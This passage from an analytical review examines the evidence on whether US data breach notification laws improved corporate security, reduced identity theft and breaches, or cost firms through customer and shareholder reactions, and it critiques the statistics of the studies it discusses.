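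Studying local businesses makes the comparison cleaner but may also make the effect smaller. California's law covers names stored with details such as Social Security or account numbers. A business such as a florist holds few of these, so it has little to lose in a breach and little reason to respond to the law. Banks and online retailers might have responded more, but a test of local businesses cannot show whether they did.

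### How far to trust the estimate

The greatest weakness of the test is that only one state had the law. The thousands of firms in California are not independent observations, because they share an economy, a labour market and local news. Murciano-Goroff clusters his standard errors by state to allow for shocks that firms in the same state may share. On his figures, the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from 0.08 to 0.58 months. But clustering relies on how much results vary between states, so it needs several states with the law and several without it. With only California in the first group, it cannot separate the effect of the law from anything else that happened there at the time, such as the aftermath of the dot-com crash. The true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

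Murciano-Goroff estimates how much more strongly firms with over 250 employees responded than smaller firms did. The standard error on that difference is 0.003 months, or about two hours. Nobody can measure a law's effect on Californian restaurants and nursing homes that precisely, so the method is failing here.

A synthetic control, the weighted blend of other states that Kesari also uses, avoids part of the problem. In Murciano-Goroff's version, software was newer in California than in the blend in twelve of the seventeen months after the law took effect, and older in the other five. The average difference of a quarter of a month is close to the main estimate but too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

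The result for larger firms has a further problem. As published, software became 0.49 months newer at firms with up to 250 employees and 1.53 months newer, or 7.9%, at firms above that size. Murciano-Goroff takes this as a sign that firms with more to lose responded more, as deterrence would predict. But the effect for all firms together should lie between the effects for the two groups, and 0.33 is smaller than both. The figures do fit together if the extra effect for larger firms has the wrong sign. If larger firms make up about 15% of the total, then

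−0.485 + 0.15 × 1.041 ≈ −0.33

and the same 15% also reconciles the two estimates that fill in hidden version numbers. On that reading, larger firms' software became about half a month *older* relative to firms elsewhere. Only the underlying data could settle whether this is a misprint. Until someone checks, the paper is poor evidence that large firms responded most.

### What the newer software was worth

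Murciano-Goroff also tested whether older software is associated with more hacking. He followed 172,613 Apache sites from 2005 to 2018, of which 423 had a hack that became public. In a regression that controls for firm size, industry and web traffic, the coefficient on the logarithm of software age is 0.17, which he interprets to mean that software one month older is associated with 18.5% higher odds of a hack.

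That interpretation treats the logarithm as if it were a number of months. Because the regression uses the logarithm of age, what matters is the ratio between two ages:

odds after / odds before = (age after / age before)<sup>0.17</sup>

Doubling the age of the software goes with 12.5% higher odds of a hack. California's law made software roughly 2% newer, which corresponds to odds about 0.3% lower (0.98<sup>0.17</sup> ≈ 0.997). Murciano-Goroff's worked example supports this reading. For a busy health-care site, he predicts that the yearly chance of a hack rises from about 1.0% to 1.4% as the software ages from one month to a year. If each month added 18.5% to the odds, they would rise more than sixfold over the same period.

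Even the 0.3% is a correlation. A firm that neglects its web server probably also has weak passwords and untrained staff, and these may have let the hackers in. But a firm that began updating its server sooner because of the law may also have improved other security measures that no outsider can observe, so the benefit could be larger than the server records suggest. The study directly measured a small change in one routine task, which is closer to what the sceptics expected than to a strong deterrent.

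### What listed companies did

In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (2023), Musaib Ashraf and Jayanthi Sunder compare listed companies as states adopted notification laws at different times. They find that companies were more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment and to have a cybersecurity officer after a law was adopted. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* uses the same adoption dates and finds that listed companies under a notification law were more likely to appoint IT executives and to fix weak IT controls.

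These findings reflect spending and management more directly than the age of a web server does. But they measure how many companies acted, so a company that raises its security budget by 1% counts the same as one that doubles it. They also depend on comparisons between early and late adopters, which can mislead if a law's effect grows over time.

Ashraf and Sunder argue more broadly that the laws led managers to take "real actions" against cyber risk, which made shares safer to hold. The cost of equity, their measure of shareholder risk, fell on average after the laws, and it fell less at companies that had already acted against cyber risk. This suggests that improved security was at least part of the reason, since those companies had less left to fix. But the same pattern could arise if investors simply expected prompt news about breaches, because they would have less to learn about a company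 that was already well protected.

Share prices also rose on key dates in the passage of the laws, which simple deterrence does not explain. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm already spends the amount on security that is best for its owners, so a law that makes breaches costlier can only reduce the firm's value. If investors welcomed the laws, they may have thought that managers were neglecting security at shareholders' expense. The laws would then have worked by alerting managers to a risk they had overlooked, and the size of the penalty would matter less.

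Companies also protected themselves without protecting their customers. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that companies held more cash after states passed notification laws, and concludes that the laws had made breaches riskier for them. Cash can cover lawyers, notices and lost business, but it doesn't prevent breaches. The extra cash may also have contributed to the lower cost of equity, because shareholders face less risk when a company holds more cash.

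### How security chiefs used the laws

Interviews with heads of corporate security help explain how a duty to notify could get managers' attention. In 2007, a law and technology clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study based on interviews with security officers in several industries. The interviews covered how organisations decide on security investment and how they responded to the new laws, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a notice from TRUST, the research centre that helped fund the study.

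*Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007) reproduces the main findings of these seven interviews. The officers reported that the duty to notify had "empowered them to implement new access controls, auditing measures, and encryption". Access controls limit which employees can open which files, and auditing records who opened them. The officers presumably knew about these measures already, but the laws gave them an argument to use with colleagues who controlled the budget or disliked the inconvenience.

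The duty to notify seems to have increased monitoring, at least at these organisations, despite the worry that disclosure gives firms a reason not to look for breaches. The officers described departments working together to monitor access to data so that they could detect, investigate and report breaches. A firm that must tell customers whose records an intruder reached needs to know who has opened which records.

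The officers also learned from other firms' disclosures. Some circulated news reports of breaches to their staff with a list of lessons, and some organisations thought "that could have been us" and fixed the same weakness in their own systems. Notification laws can therefore improve security at firms they do not cover. If a nursing home in Texas updates its server after reading about a breach in California, California's law has had an effect, but comparing the two states will not show it. Murciano-Goroff's estimate may therefore be too low.

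Seven interviews cannot show how common any of this was. Security officers also have an interest in laws that strengthen their position, and they may credit those laws with purchases their firms would have made anyway. The findings Schneier reproduces include no budgets from before and after the laws took effect.

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) reports a second set of Berkeley interviews, which shared some funding with the first. In 2008 and 2009, interviewers held two-hour conversations with nine security chiefs at large organisations, including a hospital group, a health insurer, a financial company and a telecommunications provider. The interviewers did not ask specifically about notification laws and encouraged the chiefs to talk about whatever mattered most to them. Five of the nine still named the laws as a substantial influence on their security practices.

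### The pull towards encryption

Thaw's interviewees repeatedly described buying encryption. One health-care organisation encrypted 40,000 laptops in what its security chief called a very short time, and the telecommunications company required encryption on every computer. Several of the security chiefs told Thaw they had no particular evidence that encryption would reduce identity theft. They were responding to the spread of the laws and to publicity about other firms' breaches.

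After the attacks of September 2001, the security team at one large health-care organisation set out to build the tools and skills to withstand increasingly sophisticated network attacks. Its chief said the notification laws had "reversed the whole direction", and the money went to encryption instead: "If it moves, encrypt it. If it stays there, encrypt it." The organisation gave little thought to whether anyone still used the data, although deleting unused records would have removed the risk of exposing them.

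Thaw concludes that a disclosure law with an encryption exemption in effect orders firms to buy one technology. Managers who understand little about security can easily check whether a laptop is encrypted, so they rely less on their experts to decide which threats to spend money on. He compares the result to securing a bank's vault while leaving a back window open. He accepts that losing properly encrypted data poses no plausible threat to customers. But the laws often don't define "encrypted", and Thaw points out that a file protected by Microsoft Office 2003 would probably qualify, even though an attacker could easily break that protection.

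The best statistical evidence on the exemption comes from hospitals. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008, using an annual survey that asked whether they used encryption. They separated states whose laws exempted all encrypted data, even if the thief had the key, from states with a narrower exemption or none. Some state laws excluded hospitals altogether, which provided a check.

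| State's notification law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 38% | 52% |
| Covers hospitals, narrower exemption or none | 50% | 54% |
| Excludes hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 47% | 54% |
| Excludes hospitals, narrower exemption or none | 50% | 58% |

Where the law covered hospitals, encryption adoption rose about ten percentage points more with a full exemption than without one. Miller and Tucker estimate the effect at 11 points in a regression that accounts for differences between hospitals. A full exemption made no visible difference where the law excluded hospitals, as one would expect if hospitals were responding to the exemption itself.

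Part of the ten-point difference could still be catch-up, because hospitals in the first group started well behind the others and ended roughly level with them while encryption was spreading everywhere. The check does not fully rule this out, since the hospitals in the third row had much less ground to make up. Even so, the exemption is the most likely explanation for much of the difference, and it agrees with what the security chiefs told Thaw. The shift to encryption has the best evidence of any response to notification laws.

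### Why encryption did not reduce data losses

Miller and Tucker also found that hospitals that encrypted their data did not lose it less often. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had a data loss that became public. Among otherwise similar hospitals, those with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one.

A hospital with especially sensitive data might be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose it, so Miller and Tucker estimated the effect of encryption from the hospitals that adopted it because of the exemption. The exemption gave hospitals a reason to encrypt but should not have affected their data losses in any other way. With this method, the estimated increase in data losses was larger, at 1.5 points. It came mainly from fraud by employees and from lost equipment, while thefts showed no clear change.

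Encryption cannot stop fraud by insiders, because employees who work with the data have the key. Miller and Tucker suggest that once hospitals had protected patient records against outsiders, they may have become complacent about who could open them. Staff may also have taken less care of laptops they believed were safe. In 2006, a nurse at Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan left a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients in a car, and it was stolen. The records were encrypted, but she had kept the username and password with the computer.

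Miller and Tucker present these explanations as speculation, and they had no data on how staff behaved. They also suggest that the second estimate is larger than the first because a hospital that buys encryption to satisfy a lawyer may install it less thoroughly than one that wants to protect its patients. If so, the exemption encouraged hospitals to buy encryption but gave them little reason to use it well.

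However, an increase of 1.5 points is very large. About half of the hospitals used encryption, so it would mean that encryption more than doubled the chance of a public data loss. Carelessness and complacency seem unlikely to have had so large an effect. Public data losses were rare, and volunteers compiled the list from news reports and official records, so a few extra discoveries could shift the result. It is safer to conclude that the extra encryption did not produce the fall in data losses that its supporters might have expected.

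The study also counts losses without measuring the harm they caused. A missing laptop counts as a loss even if nobody can read what is on it, and Miller and Tucker think it very likely that encryption limits the damage when thieves take data. Hospitals were also unusual in that hackers caused only 2% of their publicised breaches, against 20% in other sectors. Lost or stolen equipment accounted for more than three quarters of the hospital breaches.

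The hospital results show that judging a law by what firms buy can be misleading. In a survey of security spending, the widespread purchase of encryption would have looked like a clear success. Hospitals that bought it could tell their managers and their state that they had acted, but the employees who caused many of the losses worked much as before.

### Hiring after a breach

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, matched publicly reported breaches to online job advertisements. After a breach, firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Breaches of paper records had no such effect, which suggests that firms were reacting to a failure of computer security. The new posts were mostly for people who detect and analyse threats. Firms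 did not advertise more jobs for network architects, who design systems that are harder to attack.

Firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. An earlier version of the study, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that the public relations hiring came sooner. This resembles the damage control in Romanosky and colleagues' model. Listed companies increased their legal and public relations hiring more than private firms did. The rise in security hiring was clear at private firms but less clear at listed ones.

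The extra security jobs may still be a response to the breach rather than the law, because the study compares firms that had a breach with firms that did not. It does not compare firms that had to disclose with firms that could keep quiet.

Isolating the effect of disclosure requires knowing how much more likely firms become to advertise security jobs after a breach that stays secret. If that increase were 1.5 percentage points, disclosure would account for only half a point of the two-point rise seen after public breaches, and if it were two points, disclosure would account for none of it. The researchers could not observe these firms because their data include only breaches that became public.

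The study also cannot show whether the laws led firms that had no breach to hire more security staff as a precaution. These firms are the comparison group, so any such hiring is part of the baseline. Even a large increase in security hiring across the economy could have left the two-point result unchanged.

Bana and colleagues come closest to the effect of disclosure by measuring public attention to breaches through Google searches and online news mentions. Firms whose breaches attracted more attention increased their security hiring more, while their legal and public relations hiring rose much less, the opposite of what a firm that cared only about appearances would have done. The finding supports the conditional view that disclosure works when people pay attention. It is not conclusive, because breaches that attract more attention also tend to be more severe, and firms with more damage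 to repair need more staff. Bana and colleagues also note that most breaches attract little attention.

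## Whether breaches and identity theft fell

Reports of identity theft fell by about 6% after states adopted notification laws in the 2000s, according to the first study to measure the effect. One large study found no change in the number of breaches, while another found significantly fewer. Neither identity theft reports nor breach counts directly measure security investment.

A simple formula for the identity thefts in a state in one year shows why:

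*T* = *B* · *R* · *m* + *O*

Here *B* is the number of breaches, *R* is the average number of records exposed in each, *m* is the share of exposed records that thieves misuse, and *O* is the number of identity thefts that start another way, such as with a stolen wallet. Security investment lowers *B* or *R*, though more skilful attackers can raise them. A customer who freezes her credit file after a warning letter lowers *m*. A law can therefore reduce identity theft without changing how much firms spend on security.

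The timing of a fall in identity theft can suggest whether customers or firms caused it. Customers can act on a breach notification letter within days but may stop bothering as more letters arrive, so a quick fall that soon fades suggests that customers took precautions. Better security takes longer to install and should keep working, so a slow, lasting fall suggests that firms improved their security.

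### Identity theft in the 2000s

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An early draft had reported no significant effect. A later draft, which describes the method in detail, put the reduction at 5.7%.

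The FTC published only yearly totals, so they obtained monthly figures through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-years, which gave 800 observations for the 50 states. Their difference-in-differences analysis controlled for income, unemployment, population, other laws that protect credit, and fraud complaints, which were a proxy for identity thefts that do not begin with a breach.

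The estimated 5.7% reduction in identity theft has a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. With thefts measured per 100,000 people instead of as the logarithm of total thefts, the estimated reduction is about 4% and only marginally significant. Disclosure laws probably reduced identity theft, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed laws earlier or faster, a pattern that would have distorted the comparison. The time between the filing of a bill and the governor's signature ranged from less than a month to almost two years. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage in part to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

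They also considered whether the laws made victims more likely to complain, which would hide some of the fall in identity theft. To measure public awareness, they counted mentions of identity theft in two newspapers in each state. Controlling for these counts did not change their conclusion.

### How large a fall the estimate implies

Romanosky and colleagues describe the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their regression uses all reported identity theft. If the laws affected only the part that begins with a breach, that part must have fallen by much more. They cite a study of Secret Service cases in which 26.5% of thefts with a known source began at a firm, and a survey that puts the share at 35%. With those shares, the implied fall is

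5.7% / 0.35 ≈ 16% to 5.7% / 0.265 ≈ 22%

A fall that large would be surprising, because the laws left most customers inactive. Fewer than 10% of the people offered free credit monitoring after the ChoicePoint breach accepted it, and in an FTC survey 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Firms would therefore have had to improve their security considerably, and the small change in Californian server software is little evidence that they did. The true effect may therefore lie near the bottom of the confidence interval. A fall of 1.7% in all identity theft would require a fall of only 5% to 6% in the part caused by breaches.

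The timing of the decline fits customers taking precautions somewhat better than it fits firms investing in security. Identity theft was not significantly lower six months after a law took effect. It was 3.1% lower after a year, which was statistically significant, and 2.4% lower after eighteen months, which was not. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people briefly took more care and then began to ignore the notices. But the last two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to show that the effect faded.

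### Whether the fall lasted

Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with the FTC's yearly data. They found that the laws were followed by about 5% less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, close to the earlier result. When they extended the period to 2019, the reduction shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the laws did little to reduce data misuse in the longer term.

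Their figures support a weaker conclusion, which is that the effect shows no sign of fading but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it lasted. The confidence interval for the longer period runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 2%, so it includes the estimate for the early years. In their year-by-year results, identity theft is 3% lower one year after a law, 7% lower after five years and 9% lower after ten. None of these figures is statistically significant, and the standard error grows sixfold between the first year and the tenth.

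A longer study using this method could hardly do better, because by the end of 2009 only five states without a notification law were left for comparison.

### Which laws did better

Kesari examined whether a law's effect depends on its provisions. He took identity theft reports per 100,000 people from the FTC's annual publications since 2000 and estimated the effect of each provision separately, using weighted blends of other states for comparison.

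| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Any notification law | −5.6% |
| Firms must give notice if thieves take encrypted data together with the key | −11.5% |
| Firms must report breaches to the attorney general or another regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must give notice by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Firms must report breaches to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Individuals can sue | −3.4% |
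| Firms must give notice even if they expect no harm | +4.9% |

The first row agrees well with Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's result, despite the different method. The third row fits the conditional view, since laws that require firms to notify a regulator were associated with a larger fall than notification laws in general. But Kesari's summary of these results gives no standard errors, so the difference between 9.6% and 5.6% could be due to chance. States may also add several provisions at once when they revise a law, in which case the estimate for each provision includes part of the effect of the others. The estimate for deadlines is less reliable than the rest because the blends matched the real states poorly before the deadlines took effect.

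Identity theft could fall after firms start reporting breaches to regulators or credit agencies even if the firms spend no more on security. An attorney general can obtain compensation for victims or make a firm take steps to protect them, and a credit agency can help people freeze their credit files. Kesari treats both kinds of report mainly as ways to help consumers limit the harm, but acknowledges that his method cannot separate the possible mechanisms.

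The provisions more closely tied to firms' own incentives had mixed results. The right to sue had a small effect, perhaps because negligence and loss are hard to prove in court. Identity theft reports rose when firms had to give notice even of breaches they considered harmless, although this requirement should increase deterrence by letting firms keep fewer breaches quiet. The extra letters may have prompted more people to report thefts, but Kesari finds little evidence that notices do this. He suggests that trying to punish firms through their reputations may be counterproductive.

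The largest fall in identity theft, 11.5%, followed laws that require notice when thieves take the encryption key along with the data. These laws give firms a reason to protect the key, whereas the broad exemptions that led hospitals to buy encryption did not. However, if breaches caused no more than 35% of identity theft, breach-related theft would have had to fall by about a third or more to produce that drop. One narrow provision is unlikely to have had so large an effect, and other changes in the same states probably account for some of it.

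Other studies also find that the effect depends on the provision, though they do not all agree on which provisions help. Kesari reports that a 2016 study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff found that some provisions reduced identity theft and others increased it. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) links reductions in breaches to stricter sanctions. Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws did no better than others, but they defined strictness by the trigger for notice, the organisations covered and the right to sue. They did not test reports to an attorney general, so their finding does not contradict Kesari's result on regulators.

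Medical identity theft in California fell significantly after a 2016 rule on the format of breach notices, according to an earlier study by Kesari that Vaaler and Greenwood summarise. This is the best indication that customers' precautions matter, because a clearer notice helps patients check their insurance records but gives hospitals little extra reason to protect their servers.

Notification can help customers in this way even if firms leave the underlying weaknesses unfixed. Park (2019), whom Vaaler and Greenwood cite as an earlier sceptic of state regulation, argued that California's law left security vulnerabilities unaddressed. A duty to notify does not require repairs, so a firm complies by sending its letters even if the same attack would succeed again.

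### Opposite findings on the number of breaches

Breach counts don't depend on customers' precautions, so in principle they reflect firms' security investment more directly than identity theft does. Romanosky and colleagues nevertheless chose not to use them, because a disclosure law leads firms to report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. Vaaler and Greenwood describe a working paper by Nieuwesteeg (2017), which found that the laws significantly increased the number of notifications, although firms still reported very few of their breaches. Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten investigate the unreported breaches in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*.

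Using breach counts from 2005 to 2019, Vaaler and Greenwood estimated that a breach notification law reduced the number of recorded breaches in a state by about 4% and raised the number of exposed records by about 16%, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. They found no significant change in hacks or in employee errors. They also found no decrease when they left out the largest listed companies, shortened the period, or looked only at laws that require a report to the attorney general.

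*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, by Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), reaches the opposite conclusion. It also uses the different adoption dates of the state laws, but it follows individual firms and finds significantly fewer breaches after a law took effect. Breaches fell more at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, held more digital and other intangible assets, or operated where privacy protection was stricter. Cyberattacks and breaches that originated inside firms both fell.

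The deterrence view predicts this pattern, because firms with more sensitive data have more to lose from an announcement and so should respond more. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint IT executives and repair weak controls, which could plausibly explain the fall. The larger effect under stricter privacy protection also supports the conditional view.

### How precise the finding of no effect is

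Vaaler and Greenwood call their results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Their standard errors do not support this. These are the 95% confidence intervals, converted from logarithms:

| Outcome | Best estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 4% fewer | 24% fewer to 21% more |
| Number of records exposed | 16% more | 71% fewer to 4.6 times as many |

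In the worked example of Gordon and Loeb's model, disclosure raised a firm's private loss by a fifth and lowered its probability of a breach by about 9%. If the laws had reduced breaches by that much everywhere, Vaaler and Greenwood would probably have found no statistically significant effect. Their study gives good reason to doubt that the laws halved the number of breaches, but it cannot distinguish a modest reduction from none.

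Their claim of precision comes from a separate test, in which an effect counts as negligible if it is smaller than 36% of a standard deviation. For exposed records, this threshold is 1.74 on the logarithmic scale, so even a law that cut the number of exposed records by four fifths would count as having a negligible effect.

The test for the number of breaches uses a threshold of 6.75 breaches per state per year. But it compares this threshold with a coefficient of −0.039 from a Poisson regression, in which coefficients measure proportional change. On that scale, 6.75 would mean more than 800 times as many breaches. No realistic result could have exceeded the threshold, so the test adds no information beyond the confidence interval.

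### Comparisons with states that already had a law

The estimate for exposed records also depends heavily on the forbidden comparisons, in which states that already have a law serve as the comparison group. Vaaler and Greenwood report how much each kind of comparison contributes:

| States that adopt a law, compared with | Weight | Change in log of records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| States that have not yet adopted one | 15% | −1.52 |
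| States that adopted one earlier in the period | 47% | +0.59 |
| States that had one when the data began | 38% | +0.24 |

The weighted average is Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate of +0.147. Only the first row compares states with a law to states without one, and it shows a fall of 78%. The other comparisons carry 85% of the weight and can mislead if a law's effect grows over time, though Vaaler and Greenwood see no weighting problem in these figures.

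The 78% is not a credible estimate of the laws' effect either, because a single huge breach can multiply the number of exposed records in a state, and the comparison covers few years. As a better check, Vaaler and Greenwood used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, which avoids the forbidden comparisons, and again found no clear fall in exposed records. They could not use it for the number of breaches because it has no version for Poisson regression. Their result for the number of breaches, which conflicts with Kim, Wang and Wu's, therefore comes from the standard method alone.

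Vaaler and Greenwood may also have used the wrong dates for four states' notification laws. They date Florida's law to 2014, Texas's to 2009, and Connecticut's and Vermont's to 2012, while Romanosky and colleagues date Florida's and Texas's to 2005, Connecticut's to 2006 and Vermont's to 2007. The later dates appear to belong to statutes that amended or replaced the original ones. If so, Vaaler and Greenwood's regression treats Florida as a state without a law for nine years in which its firms already had to notify customers. Errors like this usually push an estimate toward zero, and Florida and Texas are two of the largest states.

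### Why the two studies could disagree

Vaaler and Greenwood count all breaches in a state, including those at government agencies and small organisations. Kim, Wang and Wu follow firms large enough to report on their internal controls, mostly listed companies. Suppose listed companies account for a fifth of a state's recorded breaches, and a law reduces their breaches by a quarter without affecting anyone else. The state's total would then fall by 5%, which is well within Vaaler and Greenwood's confidence interval. Both studies could therefore be right if the laws reduced breaches at these companies but had little effect elsewhere.

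Vaaler and Greenwood's test without the largest companies does not address this possibility, because it removes the firms that should have responded most. A test of only listed companies would show whether the two datasets agree about the same firms.

A firm's headquarters are a poor guide to which laws apply to it, but Vaaler and Greenwood often have no better information. If Kim, Wang and Wu also assigned companies by headquarters, their error should be larger, because a large listed company probably had Californian customers. It would then have come under California's law in 2003, and a later law in its home state would have added little to its duties.

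That makes their finding surprising. A home-state law might matter if newspapers and the attorney general there put more pressure on a company than California's do. Otherwise, some other change in the same states may have reduced breaches at about the same time.

If a law leads firms to report breaches they would previously have left unreported, the extra reports usually hide any real fall in breaches. This would make Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate too pessimistic. Their checks on health-care breaches and on breaches recorded by sources other than attorneys general gave similar results, which makes a large distortion less likely. But the smaller samples in these checks make a modest fall no easier to detect.

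More reporting should likewise make a fall in breaches harder to find in Kim, Wang and Wu's study, except when early adopters serve as the comparison group. Suppose recorded breaches in an early-adopting state rise from 20 to 30 as its attorney general begins to publish notices, while a later law in another state raises the recorded number from 20 to 24. The difference-in-differences estimate is 4 − 10 = −6, so the later law appears to have prevented six breaches, although the only change in either state was that more breaches became known.

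This is a real risk because states often began publishing breach notices long after they passed their laws. California's law took effect in 2003, but the state didn't start publishing notices until 2012. Whether this affected Kim, Wang and Wu's result depends on how much weight their estimate gives to early adopters.

Studies of firms and studies of states could reach different results because they weight observations differently. Most firms have no recorded breach in most years, and a regression on individual firms can count a small listed company as much as a large one. A regression on state totals gives more influence to states with many breaches. If the laws prevented occasional breaches at many firms but a few large organisations kept having them often, breaches at the average firm could fall noticeably while state totals hardly changed.

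### What would settle the question

The most useful next step would be to apply both methods to the same breach database, estimating the effect firm by firm and by state, separately for listed companies and all other organisations. If both methods showed a fall at listed companies and neither showed one elsewhere, the two studies would be compatible. If only the firm-level regressions showed a fall, the difference in method would be the more likely reason the studies disagree.

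Researchers would need to use the date of each state's original law and compare adopting states only with states that had not yet adopted one. They should also measure how much of a firm's business the laws covered. A retailer with 40% of its customers in states with notification laws would count as 40% covered, wherever it was headquartered. Sales by state could serve as a rough substitute where customer numbers are unavailable.

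Unreported breaches would remain the hardest problem. Researchers could reduce it by counting only breaches that outsiders discovered, for example when a payment processor traced stolen cards to a shop or the police found customer files on a criminal's computer. Such discoveries depend much less on whether the law requires the firm to disclose. If these breaches fell at data-rich companies soon after their customers' states adopted disclosure laws, that would be strong evidence that security had improved. If the fall disappeared once early adopters no longer served as the comparison group, the growth in reporting would better explain Kim, Wang and Wu's result.

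## Whether disclosing a breach costs a firm enough to change its budget

The way customers, shareholders, lenders and courts treat firms that must announce their breaches is a more direct test of the deterrence view than breach counts. Researchers have found that shoppers react little and that share prices fall mainly at small companies. Lenders, however, seem to charge firms more once a notification law passes, whether or not the firm has had a breach.

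### Customers

In 2014, criminals used malware on the tills of Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer, to steal 56 million card numbers. The journalist Brian Krebs broke the news on 2 September, apparently before the company knew. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined whether customers then shopped elsewhere.

Hydari and colleagues compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go. The breach affected the whole chain, so there were no unaffected Home Depot stores to use as a comparison group. Stores run by Lowe's, its main competitor, were also unsuitable because they would gain any customers that Home Depot lost. The researchers used one large bank's debit card transactions at the Home Depot stores, covering the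 nine weeks before the news broke and the eleven weeks starting then.

Sales at the stores near a Lowe's did not change relative to the other stores. The result was the same for distance cutoffs from one to six miles, and when stores with high and low sales were analyzed separately. Hydari and colleagues conclude that customers do not punish firms in the way notification laws rely on, so the laws may be ineffective.

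Their estimate is too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 16% to a rise of 19% for sales, and from a fall of 5% to a rise of 7% for visits. Home Depot's stores took in about $80 billion that year, so losing 2% of sales for eleven weeks would have cost about $340 million in revenue, and the study could easily have missed it. The comparison also cancels out any loss that all the stores shared. The study does rule out a mass move to Lowe's. Home Depot doesn't seem to have expected one, since its warning to investors that September listed litigation and repair costs but not lost sales.

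Home Depot is also a poor guide to firms that hold more sensitive data. US law puts the burden on the card issuer to prove that a disputed credit card charge was authorised, so a shopper whose card number leaks usually has little to lose by coming back. A leaked medical history is harder to replace than a card number. Janakiraman and co-authors, cited by Hydari and colleagues, studied a retailer that lost data from only one of its sales channels. Customers of that channel spent less there, but some switched to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded.

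The evidence on banks is mixed. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* cites work by Lending and co-authors in which banks lost deposits after a breach. It also cites work by Mikhed and Vogan in which victims froze their credit files but did not significantly switch lenders. Both findings could be right, since moving a deposit is easier than refinancing a loan.

Customers may also stay because, as Hydari and colleagues point out, a breach barely changes their estimate of the chance that their next purchase will expose their card.

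### Shareholders

The SEC's 2023 rule requires listed companies to report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K, the form for important company news. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 of these reports from 36 companies. Share prices fell by 3.1% on average between the day before the report and five trading days after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 5.6%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.5%, while larger ones gained 0.4%.

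The average fall is plausible. At edgar.tools, which analyses company filings, Block counted a fall in share price after 41 of 61 such reports, with a median change of −2.4%. But he did not subtract movements in the wider market, and fifteen of the companies in his sample appear two or three times. Some of their later reports may have been updates on an attack that investors already knew about.

The difference by size may also be exaggerated. Block sorted companies by their market value, apparently as of November 2025, when he collected the data, so a company whose shares collapsed after a breach was more likely to count as small. With only 24 reports from small companies, a few such cases could affect the result.

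Larger samples give a less clear result. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied 167 incidents that made the news between 2012 and 2022. The affected companies' shares fell by 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, about as much as in earlier research. The fall was statistically significant, or close to it, by the usual tests. However, share prices swing more than usual around bad news. The shares of similar companies also move together, so the 167 incidents provide less information than independent ones would. After the researchers corrected for both problems, the fall was no longer significant.

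Incidents in which data leaked were the exception, with a fall of about 1.3%, though even this evidence is fairly weak. The median loss in these cases was $105 million, which would be well worth spending money to avoid, even though it is hard to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Maréchal and colleagues also left out companies worth less than $300 million, so they may have missed some of the firms that suffer most.

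Investors may also react slowly. Mishra (2026), in *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value*, reports that ISS, an investor services group, analyzed 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people. The companies' shares kept pace with an index of about 3,000 US companies on the first day, but were 0.8% behind it after 51 trading days and 4.9% behind after 251. In health care, the gap reached 8.3% and then mostly closed.

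ISS sells cyber risk scores, and Mishra gives no margin of error. If a typical share's one-year return differs from the index's by 40 percentage points, the average for 176 companies would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is more than the gap. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the price data end in December 2024 and the one-year figure cannot include companies that reported in 2024.

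### The cost of disclosure and the cost of the breach

These share-price falls all combine the cost of a breach with the cost of announcing it. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) comes closer to separating the two by comparing attacks that firms disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones.

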